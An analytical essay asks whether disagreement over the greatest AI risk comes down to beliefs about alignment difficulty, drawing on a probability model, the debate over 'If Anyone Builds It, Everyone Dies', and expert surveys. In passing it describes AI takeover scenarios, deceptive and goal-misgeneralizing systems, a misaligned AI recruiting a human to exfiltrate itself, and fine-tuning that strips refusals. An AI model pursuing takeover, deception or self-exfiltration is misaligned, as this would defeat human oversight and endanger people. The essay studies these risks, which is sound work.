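# Does disagreement about which AI risk is greatest come down to how hard alignment is?

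## The claim that one belief settles the ranking, and how to test it

Some AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They disagree about how. Some expect AI systems to escape the control of the people who built them. Others worry more about a terrorist group with a very capable AI assistant, a government that uses obedient AI to make itself impossible to remove, or a race between companies and states that leads to an outcome none of them chose. Their remedies also differ and sometimes conflict. For example, people who fear runaway systems see slowing development as wise, but those who fear that a dictatorship will build advanced AI first think it would be a mistake.

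A common explanation is that people disagree about which AI risk is greatest because they disagree about alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to build very capable AI that reliably does what its developers intend and does not seek power against them. According to this explanation, people who think alignment is hard rank runaway AI first, while people who think it is easy rank human malice or folly first. Settling the technical question would therefore resolve most of the disagreement.

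### Four sources of risk

These arguments involve four kinds of cause. Misalignment is an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. Power concentration is a small group gaining lasting, unaccountable control through AI. Structural risk is harm from competition, incentives or institutions, with no single AI or person at fault.

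Published lists categorize AI risks slightly differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them by who is mainly responsible, into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. They list misuse, misalignment, structural risks and mistakes, where the AI does not know that its output will do harm. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing and safety engineering already work well against mistakes.

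Neither list has a separate heading for power concentration, which leaves a gap in the DeepMind scheme. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does against the developer's wishes, so a developer that used its own AI to take over a country would not be misusing it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) does count such a seizure as misuse, along with every other harmful use of an obedient AI. A person can fear such a seizure without fearing other kinds of misuse, or the reverse, so it helps to keep them separate.

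The categories of risk can overlap. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

Two extreme outcomes matter most for what follows. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In a human takeover, one person or a small group seizes control of a state or the world using AI that obeys them.

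### Where the claim comes from

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came close to the common explanation in 2021. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* he described two frames. People in the "caution" frame think the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too fast or too carelessly. People in the "competition" frame care most about which country or company builds it first. Karnofsky observed that people who expect alignment to be very hard tend heavily towards caution, while those who expect it to be easy are often more interested in competition. He also cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the danger from alignment failures ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

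Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a fuller statement in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The document is now historical, but its three scenarios are still the clearest introduction to the subject. They differ only in how difficult it is to develop advanced AI that is broadly safe.

In the optimistic scenario, techniques that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient for alignment, and catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. Those techniques were reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating itself according to written principles. The main risks in this scenario are toxic output, deliberate misuse, and structural risks from widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expected the structural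 risks to be among the biggest. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, and preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people or give it values, so nobody should build one.

As a claim about rankings, this implies that misalignment ranks lower the easier alignment is, but it gives much less indication of which risk would take its place. In the optimistic scenario, Anthropic listed misuse, automation and power shifts without ranking them. It also gave the disruption of society by rapid progress as a separate reason for concern, which could be catastrophic in its own right, and did not make that concern conditional on alignment.

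*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) divides the same spectrum into ten levels and lists the key sources of risk at each. At level 1, where models behave well by default, the danger is misuse and reckless choices about what to train them for. At levels 2 and 3, it is mostly systems that learn crude targets, often because of pressures on the firms that deploy them. Deceptive systems become a risk at level 4. From level 8, a sudden jump in capability makes earlier techniques useless, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. According to the paper, a competitive race to the bottom, in which firms hand decisions to badly aimed systems because their rivals are doing so, can happen at any level. It matters most when alignment is easy, because deceptive systems are then less likely to cause a catastrophe. The race therefore ranks higher when alignment is easy, even though it is no more probable.

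The bluntest version of this claim appeared in a LessWrong thread. A user, YonatanK, had argued that obedient AI is about as lethal to the average person as misaligned AI, because automation gives its owners both the means and a motive to kill very large numbers of people. One commenter replied that misuse becomes important if alignment is very easy, and that the absence of misuse doesn't help if alignment is hard. Yet the same commenter also described a danger that this split leaves out. The culture of AI systems could change so quickly that within months or years they stop caring about human welfare, even though nobody misused them and none of them disobeyed anyone.

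*Double Crux* defines a crux as a fact that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Suppose two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in, and one of them thinks it has crocodiles. If either changed their mind about the crocodiles, they would also change their mind about whether the lake is safe. The single-crux hypothesis is that people rank the sources of AI risk differently because they have different beliefs about how hard alignment is.

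On the strong version of the claim, the belief fixes the whole ranking, so two people who agree about alignment difficulty will put the four sources in the same order. On the weak version, the belief explains most of the variation, which allows for exceptions if they are fairly rare.

None of the writers above holds the strong version. Karnofsky wrote that many thorny questions would remain even if everyone knew how hard alignment was, including how soon transformative AI will arrive, whether it will improve suddenly or gradually, whether governments or private firms should lead, and what a winner should do with its advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, also rejects the idea behind the weak version. Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* (2023) collects questions on which people's estimates of catastrophe from loss of control might depend. The list grew very long, and because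 it could not be reduced to a few core questions, Mowshowitz concluded that "There is no compact central disagreement". If that is right, a single number for alignment difficulty summarizes positions on many separate disputes.

A partial answer to this is that beliefs may be correlated. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* reports that views tend to fall into two camps. People who think that aligning a system takes very elaborate training feedback also tend to think that only drastic feats by aligned AI could make the world safe, while people who think simpler feedback will do expect more modest feats to be enough. If opinions cluster like this, one number could stand in for many others, and the weak version could hold even though no single belief settles the ranking on its own.

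### A small model

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned AGI creates a risk of takeover because power is useful for almost any goal it might have, and that an aligned AGI gives its operators enough power to dominate everyone else. The second danger depends on alignment having gone reasonably well, since operators can't use an AGI to dominate others if it ignores their orders.

Suppose, then, that someone builds AI powerful enough to take control of the world. Let *m* be the chance that it is misaligned, *t* the chance that misaligned AI then takes over, and *h* the chance of a human takeover if the AI is aligned. The probability of an AI takeover is *m·t*. The probability of a human takeover is (1−*m*)·*h*. AI takeover ranks first by probability when

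*m·t* > (1−*m*)·*h*.

Moving the terms in *m* to one side gives *m*·(*t*+*h*) > *h*, and so

*m* > *h*/(*t*+*h*).

The right-hand side is a threshold, and it contains no *m* at all. Each person carries their own.

Two people might both put *m* at 0.2. One, an engineer, thinks a misaligned system would have a 50% chance of taking over, and trusts courts, company boards and armies to stop a would-be dictator. The other, a historian, thinks people would probably contain a misaligned system, but has less faith that those institutions would stop a leader from seizing total control.

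| | *m* | *t* | *h* | AI takeover | Human takeover | Threshold for *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| Historian | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 4% | 12% | 43% |

They agree exactly about the chance of misalignment, and they rank the two takeovers in opposite orders.

Alignment is still a crux for both of them. The engineer would switch sides if *m* fell below 9%, and the historian if it rose above 43%. So a belief can be a crux for both sides of a disagreement without explaining any of it. The usual way to look for the root of a dispute is to ask "what would change your mind?", and here both people could truthfully answer "alignment". But the single-crux hypothesis holds only if people's thresholds are close together or vary in step with *m*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If everyone thought misaligned AI ten times as likely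 to seize power as people with aligned AI, *m* alone would sort them into two camps at 9%, but logic doesn't require people to agree on that ratio.

For some people *m* is barely a crux at all. With *t* at 0.01 and *h* at 0.3, the threshold is 97%.

Extreme values of *m* can settle where misalignment ranks. When *m* is close to zero, AI takeover is close to impossible whatever the value of *t*, so misalignment ranks last. When *m* is close to one, misalignment ranks first, unless the person thinks misaligned AI is weak. But neither extreme settles the order of misuse, power concentration and structural risk, which can be ranked in six ways. A high *m* does make a human takeover using the most powerful systems less likely, because those systems will not obey. It does not affect what people might do with earlier, weaker systems that still follow instructions, or determine whether an engineered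 virus is likelier than a ruinous arms race.

If the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen is right, a low *m* is little reason to worry less about misuse. He argues that the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI confers, whether or not any single system is aligned. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) imagines a doomsday cult asking such a system for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system may refuse, but other groups will build systems that don't, or strip the refusals out. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. How much risk of misuse remains depends on whether a cheap recipe for mass death exists and whether institutions can keep it from the people who want it, and *m* measures neither.

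The model treats alignment as all or nothing, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung require only enough of it for the operators' purposes. It also treats the two takeovers as alternatives on separate branches. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups using AI to seize power, points out that a human coup attempt would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the seizure and could not easily have people watching over it at the same time. Someone who expects many coup attempts should therefore raise *t* as well as *h*. Also, *m* is not quite the same as alignment difficulty. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the techniques needed at the easy end of the scale are not complex, but developers have to apply them carefully. Two people could therefore agree that the technical problem is easy and still differ widely on *m*, because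 one expects companies in a hurry to skip the work.

### Three ways to test it

The most direct test is to match people who state similar views of how hard alignment is and compare their rankings. One clear case like that of the engineer and the historian is enough to refute the strong version. Such cases are weaker evidence against the weak version, because anyone who looks for exceptions will find some, and a few hand-picked ones can't show how common they are.

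Matching also takes care, because "hard" and "easy" can mean different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, uses a scale drawn by his colleague Chris Olah that runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a notoriously difficult problem in computer science. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. He also thinks it remains very possible that aligning future models will be as hard as the Apollo programme, because the evidence so far comes from models whose work people can still check by reading it. Someone who saw only his view of current models would take him for an optimist. A fair match has to compare views about very capable systems that nobody has yet released.

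Surveys can provide evidence about the weak version that single cases cannot. If a survey asks the same people about alignment difficulty and about each source of risk, an analyst can work out how much of the variation in their rankings is associated with variation in their beliefs about alignment. "Most of the variation" conventionally means that the square of the correlation coefficient exceeds one half, so the coefficient itself must exceed about 0.7, which is a demanding threshold for opinion data. Even a high correlation would not prove that beliefs about alignment determine the rankings, since a pessimistic temperament could raise both someone's estimate of alignment difficulty and their fear of AI takeover, without either causing the other.

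The remaining test is whether people who change their minds about alignment difficulty also change their ranking of risks. If alignment difficulty is the crux, someone who becomes convinced that alignment is easier than they thought should move misalignment down their list. Structured debates between experts could show this happening, but their results can be hard to interpret. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, notes that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence. The participants may have been arguing about the wrong belief. It is equally possible that nobody's view of alignment changed, in which case the project did not test the hypothesis.

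*Why They Disagree* also finds that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, and only secondarily about morals. This is consistent with the single-crux hypothesis, which names a factual belief, but equally consistent with a theory that has a dozen factual cruxes. People also sometimes adopt a conclusion first and find the crux afterwards, and the finding rests on expressed reasoning, which, as the paper acknowledges, need not match the private reasoning that produced the opinion.

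### The defender's reply

Suppose a test finds that people who expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it in weeks rank misalignment higher than people who expect this to take decades. Takeoff speed could then be a rival explanation for the ranking. A defender of the single-crux hypothesis can reply that speed is one of the things that make alignment hard, because engineers who have days rather than years to find and fix a fault may get only one try. The ten-level scale reflects this, since its top levels assume a sudden leap that makes every earlier technique inadequate. If speed affects the ranking only by changing beliefs about alignment, it is a cause of the crux rather than a rival explanation.

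The same reply works against almost any rival, which is a reason to be wary of it, but it does predict that takeoff speed should make no further difference to the ranking among people who already agree about alignment difficulty. The model suggests that it will. A fast takeoff may well raise *m*. It may also raise *t*. A commenter on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that deceptive agents are much more worrying in a fast takeoff because the AI overseers that people have checked may be much weaker than the newest systems, and because there is little time to build defences. A fast takeoff may also raise *h*, by giving whoever is ahead a lead that nobody can close. Distrust of AI companies can likewise raise *m*, if people think the companies are careless, or *h*, if they think the companies are ambitious.

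The defender could widen "alignment difficulty" to include the chance that misaligned AI succeeds in taking over. The hypothesis would then be that people who think an AI takeover is likelier rank it higher, which is true but does not explain the disagreement. The test is meaningful only if the term keeps its narrow sense of how hard it is to build very capable AI that does what its developers intend and does not turn on them.

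### Differences that only look like different rankings

Even a well-matched pair may be answering different questions. The questions may differ in period, measure or purpose, and each of these differences is common enough to check for every time.

The period matters because the sources of risk may not arrive together, so two people with the same beliefs can name different top risks if one is thinking about the next five years and the other about the century. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, argues that the real existential risk is people deliberately using power stupidly or selfishly. Its author explained in the comments that the key claim was about timing: systems short of AGI will be able to do serious harm in the wrong hands well before full AGI can do it through misalignment. The author added that if AGI simply appeared ready-made, they would broadly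 agree with a critic who wanted to keep the control problem in view.

The ranking also depends on how risk is measured. Someone might give misuse a 10% chance of killing ten million people, and misalignment a 2% chance of killing all eight billion. Misuse then ranks first by probability, but misalignment ranks first by expected deaths, at 160 million against one million. People often don't say which ordering they mean, and they also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Mowshowitz reports strong disagreement over most of twenty concrete scenarios in one online thread, and would rather ask for relative values than a yes or no. The ranking also depends on whose loss counts. YonatanK argued that, for an ordinary person's chances of survival, it is a minor detail whether a human gave the order to kill. It matters much more to someone who cares above all that humanity continues, because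 a human takeover leaves some humans alive. Even Karnofsky, who listed misaligned AI as the worst way the transition could go, noted that a struggle between human powers could turn out worse if it put people in charge who deliberately inflict suffering. Each term of the model can be multiplied by a weight for how bad the outcome would be, but people disagree about those weights too.

Finally, what people work on is a poor guide to what they fear most. In 2023, Anthropic planned to focus mainly on intermediate scenarios because it thought safety research could make the most difference there. It expected such research to do little in pessimistic scenarios, where the danger was greatest. The commenter on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* thinks power-seeking AI agents matter more than anything else for the long-term future, but says the best response might be governance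 or security work instead of technical alignment. Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category than the others, but leave them out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to supply.

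## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its critics: a case the claim fits

The single-crux hypothesis should fit best where people disagree most about alignment, and few published disagreements are wider than the one over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

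Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book. He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way at about 8%. He therefore considers the other causes combined about three times as likely as misalignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider by far the most likely cause.

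### Why the book puts misalignment so far ahead

The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour in training scores well, rather than writing its goals themselves, and many different goals can produce the same good score. *IABIED Book Review*, posted on LessWrong, gives an example that the book leaves out. In 2022, researchers trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin.

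Placing the coin at random during training helps with that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think nothing similar will work for an ASI, because it will have options that nobody could include in its training. They use human evolution as an analogy. It favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. An ASI's goals could depart from its training in the same way, and for most goals it might end up with, keeping humans alive is not the best use of the available matter and energy. They argue that trial and error won't fix this either, because engineers can survive mistakes with a weak system but wouldn't survive the first serious mistake with an ASI. They would have no chance to correct it, much as a space probe that fails after launch usually can't be repaired.

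The second half of the argument is that a misaligned ASI would win. It could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

If both halves are right, it hardly matters who builds the ASI. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer proposals to entrust the work to a single international institute by saying that a team of alchemists from many countries can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. A dictator would do no better, because a human takeover requires an AI that obeys. In the model above, *m* is close to one, so *h*, the chance of a human takeover if the AI is aligned, is multiplied by a number close to zero.

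This reasoning applies only to superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using a much weaker AI to make a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population. They worry that people would learn the wrong lesson from the attack. AI companies might say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and ask to be left free to build a better AI for defending against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how likely such an attack is. Their ranking is therefore clearest when it combines probability with severity, since a bioweapon that leaves survivors is a smaller loss than extinction.

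### How Adelstein reaches 2.6%

Adelstein lists five things that could prevent disaster and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance of disaster still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be enough for alignment | 70% | 27% |
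| Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The two alignment steps together cut the risk by a factor of eleven, compared with about three and a half for the other three steps combined. Adelstein is hopeful about ordinary training because developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce friendly behaviour and can train for it in many settings. If that fails, he expects researchers to have years in which AI can help them with alignment, along with tools for reading a model's internal workings and tests designed to draw out misbehaviour.

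Adelstein does not derive the 8% in this way. He does not divide it between misuse, human takeover and anything else, so his figures show that misalignment ranks below the other sources combined, but not which of them he would put first. The two figures also cover different periods. The 8% is for the near future, but he told one critic that his first step covers any time up to the very distant future. Restricting both figures to the near future could only widen the gap. His ranking by badness is different again, because he thinks most of the value at stake would be lost in futures where humanity survives but does much less well than it could.

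He still takes misalignment seriously. He compares the risk to being driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven, and encourages readers to work on alignment.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied at length to Adelstein in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He mainly objects to the method, because anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms shows that splitting the question into stages can also make extinction look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving ASI in each of the next hundred years, its chance of dying out at some point is 63%. The host of the podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026) pressed Adelstein on the same point.

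Adelstein answers that each of his numbers already assumes the earlier steps have failed. Harms doubts that he made this adjustment, because some of the reasons for optimism in the third step, such as training the AI in many environments, must already have failed in the second. The objection has merit, but the correction would have to be large to change the ranking. Even if the third step offered no protection at all, the final figure would be 8.6%, just above the 8% for everything else.

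### Is alignment the only thing they disagree about?

*IABIED Book Review* divides the book's case into four claims: general intelligence is extremely powerful, ASI is likely to arrive in the near future, aligning it is extremely difficult, and a misaligned ASI would cause human extinction, which would be bad. The review finds that sophisticated critics contest the claim about alignment most, and it calls beliefs about that claim "a key crux" for how to govern AI. This is close to the single-crux hypothesis, although it concerns policy, with the case for stopping resting on alignment being very hard and the case for building on it being easy.

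The author also assumes for the sake of the review that the other three claims are true, having seen no high-quality arguments against them. Other critics contest them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that besides how hard alignment is, the book fails to settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

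Disagreement over whether a misaligned AI could win is modest. Adelstein gives it an 80% chance if nobody has stopped it by then. He thinks it might need experiments too conspicuous to hide, and that a cheap technology for killing everyone may not exist. Harms replies that an ASI nobody suspects could run its experiments openly and pay for what it needs, and that it could use robots with guns if no exotic weapon were available. Kraus is more sceptical because there could be billions of other capable AI agents by the time a full superintelligence emerges, and if people have aligned even some of them reasonably well, those might help to stop it.

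The disagreement over warning signs is much wider. Adelstein expects a misaligned AI to attempt something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and thinks people would then probably shut it down, as some countries turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A disaster clear enough to alarm everyone would probably involve a much weaker AI, and people might conclude that superintelligence was a separate matter. They point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a lab leak had caused it. But they think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government were ready to push for one. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled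 the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

Harms adds that Adelstein's 60% requires many things to go right: the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join forces, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He thinks governments would more likely close civilian projects and invest heavily in state-controlled ones, racing each other for supremacy.

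Takeoff speed is harder to classify. Harms says the book's core argument doesn't depend on it. Kraus thinks it might, because a sudden jump in ability would explain why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be fatal. If ability grew gradually, engineers could use each generation of AI to help align the next. Adelstein is counting on something similar when he expects years of help from AI. So in this case, much of the disagreement over speed is part of the disagreement over alignment.

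### Changing one belief at a time

Adelstein's five steps can be fitted to the model. His two alignment steps put *m*, the chance that the AI is misaligned, at 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. His last two steps put *t*, the chance that a misaligned AI takes over, at 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no such breakdown. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough. Yudkowsky opposes giving specific probabilities for doom, though according to Kraus he once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If *m* times *t* is 99%, neither can be lower than 99%. The table below sets one of Adelstein's probabilities at a time to 99%, keeping his 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence.

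| | *m* | *t* | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelstein's own figures | 9% | 32% | 2.6% |
| Only *t* changes | 9% | 99% | 8.0% |
| Only *m* changes | 99% | 32% | 29% |
| Both change | 99% | 99% | 88% |

If Adelstein accepted everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about warning signs and about who would win, his estimate of the risk from misalignment would only rise to equal his 8% for the other sources. If he accepted only their view of alignment, it would be more than three times that 8%. The ratio would probably be even higher, because some of the 8% presumably depends on superintelligence that obeys someone. So the disagreement about alignment difficulty is enough to reverse his ranking and the other disagreements are not, as the single-crux hypothesis predicts.

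Disagreement about how hard alignment is does not explain the whole gap between the two sides. A 29% chance of AI takeover would make misalignment the greatest risk, but most worlds with superintelligence would still escape a takeover. To reach near-certainty, Adelstein would also have to give up his hopes about near misses and about the AI's weakness.

The size of the remaining gap depends partly on how one counts a shutdown after a near miss. Harms prefers to count it as a way of not building superintelligence, since the book expresses hope that people will choose not to build it. Counted that way, Adelstein's estimate of the chance of disaster if superintelligence is built and nobody shuts it down is 9% × 80%, or about 7%. Changing *m* alone raises it to 79%, which closes most of the gap to 99%.

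Harms's account of the dispute also fits the claim. He thinks the most central difference is over whether current models are aligned. Adelstein, he says, regards models like Claude as already aligned and sees the danger in later ones. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned and that the models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. He also says their disagreement about training methods is the hardest to resolve.

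### The two extremes and the people between them

The case is more informative about pessimists than about optimists. With *m* at 99%, an AI takeover ranks above a human takeover using superintelligence unless *t* is around 1% or less. People that pessimistic about alignment can therefore disagree about almost everything else and still rank the two the same way.

A low *m* does not have the same effect. With Adelstein's figures, a human takeover ranks above an AI takeover only if *h* is above about 3%. Someone who agreed with all five of his steps, but trusted governments and companies enough to put *h* at 2%, would still rank misalignment first. *IABIED Book Review* describes an even more confident group, the "singularitarians", who think alignment is fairly easy and expect superintelligence to bring abundance. Adelstein needs both his optimism about alignment and his 8% to rank the other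 sources higher, and he gives no argument for the 8%.

Even a pessimist about alignment may not care much which AI risk is greatest. Harms is about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, yet he criticizes Adelstein's five steps for leaving out other routes to disaster: a single power-hungry rogue ASI could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people could gradually lose control through economic competition. He argues that a catastrophe from misuse would support the book's call for a halt just as well as one from misalignment. He admits in a footnote that this comes close to swapping one claim for another.

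Yudkowsky and Soares are also more pessimistic than Adelstein at every step, so the arithmetic can't rule out that a more pessimistic temperament explains both their view of alignment and their ranking of AI risks.

For people between the extremes, *t* and *h* matter much more, as they did for the engineer and the historian. If one side of a dispute puts *m* at 9% and the other near 99%, the dispute can't show how much *t* and *h* matter among people whose views of alignment are closer together.

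## Three expert surveys that ranked AI risks

The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was between people with very different views. Many people who work on AI risk hold views somewhere in between, and surveys can show how they rank the sources of risk. Three surveys conducted between 2020 and 2026 asked experts to compare several AI risks at once. None reports how hard respondents thought alignment was, so the surveys can test the single-crux hypothesis only indirectly, by showing whether answers vary as they would if they depended on one underlying belief.

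### Five scenarios and "other"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the oldest of the three and the most useful here, because its respondents gave probabilities. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The 75 who replied gave the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was what had happened.

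| Scenario | What happens | Risk source |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control over the future | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some control | Misalignment |
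| War | Humans fight a war that would not have led to catastrophe without AI | Mainly structural risk |
| Misuse | People deliberately misuse AI, other than in such a war | Misuse |

Power concentration was not a separate scenario. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts permanent dictatorships and oligarchies under misuse, but a respondent could equally have put them under "other".

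The five scenarios had similar median probabilities, between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. Individual respondents differed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ranged from 5% to 20%.

The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined probability of 50%. That is more than the sum of the three separate medians, which is possible because medians don't add up as averages do. So about half of these researchers thought misaligned AI was at least as likely as everything else combined. The single-crux hypothesis should explain this kind of disagreement.

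### What one belief would predict

Asking people to assume a catastrophe removes their disagreement about how likely one is, and leaves only their ranking of the causes by probability. In the model of the two takeovers, if one of them has happened, the chance that it was an AI takeover is

*m·t* / (*m·t* + (1−*m*)·*h*).

With the engineer's values of *t* and *h*, this share is 34% when *m* is 5%, 71% when *m* is 20% and 91% when *m* is 50%. If every researcher agreed with the engineer about *t* and *h* and they differed only about *m*, those more pessimistic about alignment would give more weight to all three misaligned-AI scenarios and less to war and misuse. Answers about the three misaligned-AI scenarios should therefore correlate positively with each other and negatively with answers about war or misuse.

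Some negative correlation would appear even if no belief connected the answers, because they have to add up to 100%. Anyone who gives more to one scenario must take it from another. To see how large this effect is, suppose there are *k* options, that the answers to each have the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The total is always 100%, so its variance is zero. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances and all the covariances, which gives

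0 = *k*σ² + *k*(*k*−1)ρσ², and so ρ = −1/(*k*−1).

*The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, a paper on a psychological test of motivation, gives the same formula for any set of scores with a fixed total. For six options, the formula gives an average correlation of −0.2.

This average is the same whether the hypothesis is right or wrong, so only the way individual correlations differ from it can test the hypothesis. Suppose one belief explains half the variation in every answer, raising the three misaligned-AI scenarios and lowering the other three options by the same amount. That belief adds 0.5 to the correlation between two options in the same group of three and subtracts 0.5 from the correlation between two options in different groups. The other half of the variation must also sum to zero across the six options, which contributes −0.1 (half of −0.2) to every pair's correlation.

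| How much of the variation one belief explains | Correlation between two misaligned-AI scenarios | Correlation between a misaligned-AI scenario and war or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Half | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| All | +1 | −1 |

The middle row shows roughly what the weak version of the hypothesis predicts, and the bottom row shows a simple form of the strong version. When a reader asked about correlations after the results came out, Clarke replied that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". Few people would call a correlation of −0.6 weak, and with 75 respondents, one that strong would rarely look weak by chance. So the survey is some evidence against even the weak version.

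### Why the evidence is limited

The respondents were unsure of their answers, which weakens this evidence because guesswork hides real patterns. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). Clarke and colleagues also told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke suspected that the correlations could have been stronger without this rule. The −0.2 baseline is also approximate, because people skipped answers and because some options varied about twice as much as others.

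A more serious problem is that people who agree on how hard alignment is can disagree about how misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. Suppose two researchers both think alignment is nearly impossible. One expects a single system to become far more capable than the rest, and puts 80% on "Superintelligence". The other expects many systems to go wrong together, and puts 80% on influence-seeking AI. Both rank misalignment first, as the hypothesis predicts, but their answers lower the correlation between the two scenarios.

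Adding up each person's three misaligned-AI answers would avoid this problem, but the total for everything else would always be 100% minus that sum, so the two totals would have a correlation of −1 whatever anyone believed. Only a separate question about alignment difficulty could show whether views on it explain the split. However, *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* notes that when scores have a fixed total, their covariances with any outside measure add up to zero. If pessimism about alignment goes with higher answers on misaligned AI, it must also go with lower answers on the remaining options taken together, so the second finding would not be extra support for the hypothesis.

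Fixed totals also make it hard to compare people with each other. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, shows this with invented scores for ten students on four attributes. All ten had the same score on the fourth. After Clemans adjusted each student's scores to add up to 100, the fourth attribute varied about twice as much as any other, entirely because the students differed on the other three.

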